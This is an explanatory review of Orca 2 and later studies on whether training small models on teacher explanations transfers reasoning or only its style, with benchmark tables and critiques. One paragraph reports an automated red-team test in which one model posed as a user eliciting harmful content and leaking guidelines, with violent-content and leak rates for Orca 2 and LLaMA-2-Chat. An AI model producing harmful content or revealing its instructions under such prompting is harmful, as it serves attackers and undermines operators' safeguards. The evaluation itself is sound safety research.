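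That conclusion about specialising is reasonable, and the experiment also makes the opening example less anecdotal, since the team compared GPT-4's messages on many stories. But Orca 2 had been trained on 5,000 examples of this exact task, so the experiment doesn't test whether it can choose a strategy for an unfamiliar one. The team also didn't train a student with the message left in, or one on the correct orders alone. The second would have been easy to arrange, because whoever scrambles a story knows its original order.

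### When the cautious message helps

The team tested Orca 2 with an empty system message and with the generic one from training, which they call the cautious system message. They say the cautious message gave a small boost on the reasoning tests, but the 13B model's detailed results are more mixed. ARC Easy consists of school science questions, and the last row shows the share of summaries in which GPT-4, acting as judge, found content that the source text didn't support.

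| | Empty message | Cautious message |
|---|---|---|
| DROP | 58.0 | 70.9 |
| GSM8K | 59.1 | 65.7 |
| AGIEval | 49.9 | 48.2 |
| RACE | 82.9 | 79.2 |
| ARC Easy | 92.9 | 85.3 |
| Hallucination in summaries (lower is better) | 11.0 | 29.0 |

The message raises the six-benchmark average from 64.5 to 66.9, close to ChatGPT's 67.7. Nearly all of the increase comes from DROP and GSM8K, whose questions often take several operations and resemble ones Orca 2 had trained on. On easy science questions, the extra work seems to have lowered accuracy.

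Summaries suffered most, with the hallucination rate on a set of meeting transcripts rising from 11.7% to 48.9%. Mitra and colleagues read the outputs and found that Orca 2 sometimes added its own inferences to the summary, many of them true but absent from the source. This is a problem for the idea of cautious reasoning, because a model that had learned when to reason at length should have held back here. The cautious message doesn't tell it to work step by step. Perhaps Orca 2 came to associate the message with long reasoning because the two appeared together so often in training.

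With the empty message, Orca 2's hallucination rate is about half of the first Orca's 22.7%. Almost all of the improvement comes from one of the three summarisation tests, writing a clinical note from a doctor-patient conversation, where the rate fell from 42.7% to 9.7%. Orca 2 had practised nearly the same task on the 2,000 synthetic conversations, and some of the prompts used with them explicitly warned against fabrication. The rate rose slightly on the web questions, from 10.4% to 11.5%, and fell on the meetings, from 15.2% to 11.7%.

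### Chat, knowledge and safety

Human raters had liked the Berkeley group's student models, but the models' benchmark scores stayed flat. Orca 2 shows nearly the opposite pattern. It beats the 13B LLaMA-2-Chat on all six reasoning tests, but on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores two-turn conversations out of ten, it gets 6.15 to LLaMA-2-Chat's 6.64. So a pleasing chat style can't explain Orca 2's benchmark scores, though familiarity with the answer format still might.

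Mitra and colleagues attribute Orca 2's lower scores in the second turn to a lack of conversations in its training data. That doesn't explain why it trails LLaMA-2-Chat, because both models lose about 1.1 points between the turns and Orca 2 is already behind in the first, by 6.69 to 7.17. In the model card for the smaller version, *Orca 2 7b*, Microsoft advises fine-tuning the model for chat or for a specific task before using it.

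In zero-shot tests on MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, Orca 2 scored 57.7, compared with 49.1 for the 13B LLaMA-2-Chat and 58.5 for the 70B version. Orca 2 appears to match a model five times its size when the prompt contains no worked examples. Meta's published scores for LLaMA-2, measured with worked examples, are 54.8 for the 13B model and 68.9 for the 70B. Against those scores, Orca 2 leads the 13B model by only 3 points and trails the 70B model by 11. Mitra and colleagues point out the difference, and add that Orca 2 seems to gain less from worked examples than larger models do.

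The Orca 2 paper also concedes much of the Berkeley group's point about knowledge. It says instruction tuning can teach a model how to solve a task but doesn't necessarily teach it new facts, so the model's knowledge is still limited to what the base model learned in pre-training. It recommends small models for reasoning over material in the prompt or for narrow specialities. The scores fit that advice. Orca 2 is ahead of ChatGPT on RACE, where the passage contains the answer, and 11 points behind it on MMLU, where the model has to supply the facts.

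Unlike LLaMA-2-Chat, Orca 2 had no safety training through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide further training. The team had one language model play a user who tries to elicit harmful material and another judge the replies. The judge marked 13.47% of Orca 2's replies as violent content, compared with 0.17% of LLaMA-2-Chat's. Part of the gap arises because Orca 2 tended to argue against violent positions, which the test penalises, while LLaMA-2-Chat tended to decline to answer, which the test rewards. Orca 2 leaked its guidelines less often, in 24% of attempts compared with 70% for LLaMA-2-Chat.

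### Tests outside Microsoft

Microsoft released Orca 2's weights for research use, so others could test them. In *Adding Evaluation Results*, an automated account called leaderboard-pr-bot posted the 7B version's scores from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on Hugging Face, which also hosts the weights. Five of the leaderboard's six tests also appear in the Orca 2 paper, and the table compares the scores on three of them.

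| Orca 2 7B | Microsoft, zero-shot | Leaderboard, with worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.7 | 56.4 |
| ARC Challenge (harder science questions) | 78.4 | 54.1 |
| GSM8K | 47.2 | 14.7 |

The MMLU scores roughly agree. For ARC, the leaderboard compares the probabilities the model assigns to the text of each option instead of asking it to pick one, which is a different and usually harder test. Orca 2's maths score depends heavily on how it is tested. On GSM8K, the leaderboard provides five solved examples, which should help, but the score is less than a third of Microsoft's. The leaderboard's program may have failed to find many of the answers, or the examples may have led Orca 2 away from the style of solution it was trained to write.

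Orca 2 did better in an outside test of summarising. Vectara, a company that builds question-answering software, had models summarise documents for its *hallucination leaderboard* and used a detection model to look for unsupported claims. It found them in 2.5% of the 13B Orca 2's summaries, 1.9% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's and 1.8% of GPT-4's. The models ranked in the same order in Microsoft's own tests, but the gaps there were much larger, with rates of 11.0%, 6.4% and 2.8%. Orca 2 also wrote shorter summaries, averaging 66 words to GPT-4's 81, which leaves less room for mistakes. OpenAI's o1, a far stronger model from a year later, scored 2.4%, so a good result on this test is no evidence of strong reasoning.

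## Whether training on explanations transfers reasoning or its appearance

If a student model like Orca learns reasoning from its teacher's explanations, its gains should carry over to unfamiliar problems and shrink when the explanations are wrong. If it learns only the form of the explanations, damaged ones should teach it nearly as well as sound ones. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested both predictions, mostly with stronger students than LLaMA and longer reasoning traces than GPT-4 wrote for Orca.

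### The case for transfer

After Orca 2, Microsoft built Orca-3 by training the 7-billion-parameter Mistral base model on about 25 million pairs of instructions and responses. Language-model agents generated the pairs from raw documents and code files, a method described in *AgentInstruct* (2024). Orca-3 scored 54% higher on GSM8K and 40% higher on AGIEval than Mistral's own instruction-tuned version. Both started from the same base model, but the comparison doesn't control for the amount or kind of training data.

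Sahaj Agarwal and Ahmed Awadallah, who co-wrote the first Orca paper, also worked on Phi-4-reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter model that Microsoft released in 2025. Its teacher was OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, which means it learned through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. In its technical report, Microsoft says Phi-4-reasoning outperformed a model five times its size that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on traces from its own reasoning model, R1.

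DeepSeek ran a cleaner comparison in its 2025 paper on R1. It trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model from Alibaba, directly with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. It trained another on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems, the copy trained with reinforcement learning scored 47.0% and the copy trained on examples scored 72.6%. With that much training, the model improved more by learning from R1's text than through its own trial and error.

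These scores are high largely because the base models are stronger. *The Emperor's New Reasoning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-32B scored 82.0% on GSM8K before any fine-tuning. The first Orca scored 26.5% after training on five million explanations. DeepSeek's two copies share a base model, so it can't explain the gap between them, but the experiment doesn't show what in R1's text helped.

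### Keeping the form and changing the content

Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance*, tried to isolate the effect of a reasoning trace's form. They analysed 17,000 successful traces from a reasoning model and found that nearly all of them moved between stages with stock phrases such as "Wait", "Let me check" and "What if". They wrote these stages and phrases into a prompt and had GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, solve problems that way, much as Orca's developers had used system messages. They kept about 18,000 solutions with correct answers and made another version of the set with wrong answers. For comparison, they used 18,000 real R1 traces and the same data without the traces. The table shows the results for an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, and both columns cover competition maths problems.

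| Further training data | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 16.7 |
| Questions and answers only | 78.8 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o traces, wrong answers | 80.2 | 26.7 |
| GPT-4o traces, right answers | 83.4 | 46.7 |
| R1 traces | 89.0 | 53.3 |

The student trained only on questions and answers is the control that the Orca paper lacks. It barely improved, so the traces clearly produced most of the gain here. It is unclear whether they would have helped LLaMA as much, because Qwen could already solve three quarters of the MATH500 problems.

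GPT-4o scored 16.7 on AIME with the same prompt, but its student scored 46.7, so the student can hardly have copied this ability from GPT-4o. More likely, training on the traces led it to work longer and check its work, which brought out ability that Qwen already had.

The paper's title overstates its results. When the GPT-4o traces ended in wrong answers, they kept about half of their benefit on MATH500 and a third on AIME, where ten percentage points are three problems. Lippmann and Yang write that the reasoning in these traces is correct until the answer, and they say they don't claim that style alone improves reasoning.

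Yang and colleagues damaged the content more thoroughly. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in maths, on only ten examples for each benchmark.

| Ten training examples | Average over five maths tests |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 37.8 |
| Correct solutions | 64.0 |
| Solutions with wrong answers | 62.6 |
| Steps in disrupted order | 52.4 |
| Garbled characters | 51.6 |
| Mismatched solutions | 46.7 |
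| Answers without steps | 8.3 |

Ten examples can't contain much mathematics, and using up to 2,500 per subset brought no further gain. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model mostly learned a format. That's convincing for this model, although the mismatched solutions gave only a third of the benefit, so the content still mattered.

It is much less convincing as an account of Orca. The same ten examples moved DeepSeek-Math-7B from 9.9 to 10.2 and a 7B Mistral model from 3.7 to 3.9. Orca's base model, LLaMA, got 14.5% on GSM8K in earlier tests, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B starts at 59.4%, so LLaMA had far less maths ability for a change of format to bring out. Answer extraction may also have distorted some scores. Yang and colleagues got 4.4% on MATH500 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, while *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) reports 13%, also without worked examples.

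Chandra and colleagues had the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 solve maths problems and trained the 2-billion-parameter version on its solutions. The smaller model scored 23% on MATH500 after training on solutions with correct final answers, 19% after training on solutions with wrong final answers, and only 17% after training on correct solutions written by people. On GSM8K, it scored slightly higher after training on the solutions with wrong answers (40%) than on those with correct ones (38%).

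That result is weaker evidence for the importance of form than it appears. The group checked by hand ten solutions with wrong final answers and ten with right ones. Six of the ten with wrong answers had only minor problems, while four of the ten with right answers were fundamentally flawed. One of those four double-counted the ways to choose a student's courses and still arrived at the correct total of nine. A wrong final answer is therefore a poor sign of wrong reasoning, and training on such solutions is a weak test of whether content matters.

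The group's next experiment is a much better test. They had the large Gemma write thoroughly flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these in different proportions with its solutions that had reached the correct answer.

| Share of thoroughly flawed solutions | Student's score on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 23 |
| 25% | 18 |
| 50% | 14 |
| 75% | 12 |
| 100% | 8 |

The flawed text was about as easy for the student to predict as the rest, with a starting loss of 0.59 compared with 0.57. So the form stayed roughly constant while the score fell by almost two thirds, to below the 12% that the base model gets without training. If only form transferred, the score should have stayed near 23%. Content mattered even more on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines a few given numbers to reach an exact target. The student scored 36% after training on solutions with right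 answers and 16% after training on solutions with wrong answers.

Orca's developers described no step for removing their teachers' wrong answers. Judging by the Gemma results, explanations with a mistake near the end probably did Orca little harm, while explanations that were wrong throughout would have made it worse. It is unknown how many of its five million queries produced each kind.

### Gains on unfamiliar problems

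Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, reported in August that students absorb a teacher's way of reasoning and not its answers to particular problems. Their method, on-policy distillation, differs from imitation. The student writes its own attempt at a problem, and the teacher scores each token yₜ of it, given the text so far:

Aₜ = log p_teacher(yₜ) − log p_student(yₜ).

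Training moves the student's probability for each token toward the teacher's.

The group collected 25,000 maths problems that the teacher solved in all four attempts and 25,000 that it never solved. Students trained on either set ended up almost equally accurate. Those trained on the unsolved problems had no correct solutions from the teacher to copy, so they must have learned something more general. Training on English maths problems also raised scores on Chinese ones, on longer problems made by chaining several together, and on programming.

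Students that shared a base model with their teacher approached its level on all of these tests, while students with a different base model improved mostly on the kind of problem used in training. In one case, a 7B teacher that shared the student's base model produced a much stronger student than a more accurate 14B teacher that did not.

GPT-4 and LLaMA do not share a base model, and Orca 2 likewise improved mostly on benchmarks whose training questions were in its training data. The resemblance is only suggestive, because Orca's developers trained on finished text and never had GPT-4 score Orca's own attempts.

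Accuracy on new problems can also rise without the student learning when to think hard. In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models problems in arithmetic, logic and common sense, and correlated the length of each model's reasoning with the time people needed for the same problem. The average correlation was 0.64 for R1, 0.34 for six students that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning traces, and 0.53 for ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same six models. The students used about 2.4 times as many tokens per correct answer as the instruction-tuned versions.

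Hu and colleagues' conclusion that the students only mimic R1 seems too harsh. The students averaged 90.0% accuracy, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary versions, and on syllogisms they scored 96.4%, compared with 83.9%. Human reaction times also measure how human-like a model's effort is, not whether its reasoning is sound. And DeepSeek trained most of these students from raw base models, not from the instruction-tuned versions, so the 0.53 isn't strictly the "before" score that the study treats it as. Still, the students reason at length whether or not a problem needs it, as Orca 2 did under its cautious system message, which lowered its accuracy on easy science questions.

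In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (October 2026), Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues trained two students of different strength on the same explanations of chemical reactions. The teacher, Moonshot's Kimi K3, was shown the products of 40,000 reactions and explained them. When the students predicted the products of 5,000 other reactions, an 8B Qwen model's accuracy rose from 1.2% before training to 31.0% after, and a newer 27B Qwen model's rose from 26.3% to 79.0%, above Kimi K3's own 57.4%.

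Both students were trained on the same text, so the difference must come from the students. This supports the Berkeley group's earlier claim that a better base model matters more than more imitation data. The 27B student's lead over its teacher is less remarkable given that Kimi K3 had no training on this dataset, which often leaves out the reagent that drives the reaction. Part of the student's gain came from writing less, since more than half of its attempts before training hit the length limit without reaching an answer.

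The 8B student's new skill was fragile. When the researchers told it that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was, it abandoned 22–32% of its correct answers, compared with 3–6% after a neutral request to review them. It corrected only about 6% of its wrong answers. Asking it to think longer didn't help either. Before training, the student reconsidered its steps in every trace. After training on Kimi K3's traces, which seldom included such reconsideration, it did so in 13% of them.

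The student model had learned to reason like its training text, including never revisiting earlier steps. GPT-4 also wrote most of its explanations for Orca in a single pass, so Orca may well have had the same weakness. The researchers didn't run these tests on the 27B student, and a stronger student might do better on them.

### A teacher that suits the student

A third position is that reasoning can transfer through text, but only through text that the student model can absorb. Mitra and colleagues started from a similar idea when they argued that a small model may need a different strategy from GPT-4's.

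Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Quality-Utility Paradox*, tested the idea with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen maths model. They compared four sets of solutions to the same 34,000 problems, using two training methods. One was ordinary fine-tuning, which Orca also used. The other, dynamic fine-tuning, multiplies the loss on each token by the probability the student assigns to it, so the student learns less from low-probability tokens. The scores are averages over five maths tests.

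| Source of the solutions | Ordinary fine-tuning | Dynamic fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| The student itself | 22.7 | 37.1 |
| The student, with GPT-5.2's corrections | 19.6 | 34.1 |
| The original dataset | 16.7 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 23.3 | 30.0 |

GPT-5.2's solutions got the highest marks from automatic graders but were the worst training data under dynamic fine-tuning. The score rose to 39.1 when a larger Qwen model corrected the student's solutions in the student's own style, so corrections helped as long as their wording was familiar.

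Qian and colleagues write in their abstract that the stronger model's data "consistently" does worse, but in their table GPT-5.2's solutions do slightly better under ordinary fine-tuning. Dynamic fine-tuning is also designed to favour familiar text. They used only problems that the student could already solve at least once in eight attempts, which leaves out the harder ones, where a strong teacher can help most.

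Another study from October 2026, *Beyond the Answer* by Li, Shi and colleagues, bears more directly on Orca. It uses questions that require combining facts from several supplied passages. They trained an 8B Qwen model, the student, on one such benchmark, MuSiQue, and tested it on MuSiQue and others, including 2WikiMultiHopQA. In their own method, another model revises the student's attempts, and a frozen copy of the student helps choose which version to train on.

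| Training data | MuSiQue (trained on) | 2WikiMultiHopQA (not trained on) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | 51.6 |
| Answers only | 56.2 | 47.9 |
| The student's own correct traces | 42.6 | 52.1 |
| The student's traces, revised and selected | 58.4 | 68.6 |

Training on answers alone worked very well on the familiar benchmark but slightly hurt performance on the unfamiliar one. If LLaMA behaves similarly, a model trained on FLAN's short answers might have matched Orca on tests that resemble FLAN and fallen behind elsewhere. In that case, a single benchmark score would have been a poor way to judge explanation tuning, even with the missing control. Training on the revised traces gave the best results on both benchmarks, but the method also puts extra weight on the answer during training, so the gains can't be attributed to the traces alone.

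These results support Orca 2's premise, that text suited to the student can teach it better than text a stronger model writes by default, more than they support its method. Chandra and colleagues also found this when they had the large Gemma paraphrase human solutions without changing their content, which raised a 9B student's MATH500 score from 30% to 37%. But in Orca 2, Mitra and colleagues chose strategies for whole categories of tasks and left the wording to GPT-4, whereas the methods that worked best in 2026 start from the student's own attempt at each problem and repair it.

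A small model doesn't always learn best from a weaker teacher. In Lippmann and Yang's experiments, a 3-billion-parameter Llama scored 68.4 on MATH500 after training on R1's traces and 64.2 after training on GPT-4o's imitations of them.

### Why developers began to hide their models' reasoning

In 2023, Orca's developers could collect a million GPT-4 explanations through an ordinary paid service. Reasoning models made such text far more valuable. Training on only 18,000 of R1's reasoning traces more than tripled Qwen's AIME score, so a company that shows its model's full reasoning also gives its competitors training data. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) name Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as developers that hide the full reasoning or show a summary instead. R1 and Kimi K3 show theirs in full, which is one reason researchers use them as teachers so often.

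Some laboratories have also accused others of training on their models' outputs without permission. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of this in DeepSeek's work, but it did not publish the evidence. Anthropic made similar allegations in 2026. Even a true allegation would not establish how much of the accused company's model came from the copied text and how much from the company's own base model and reinforcement learning.
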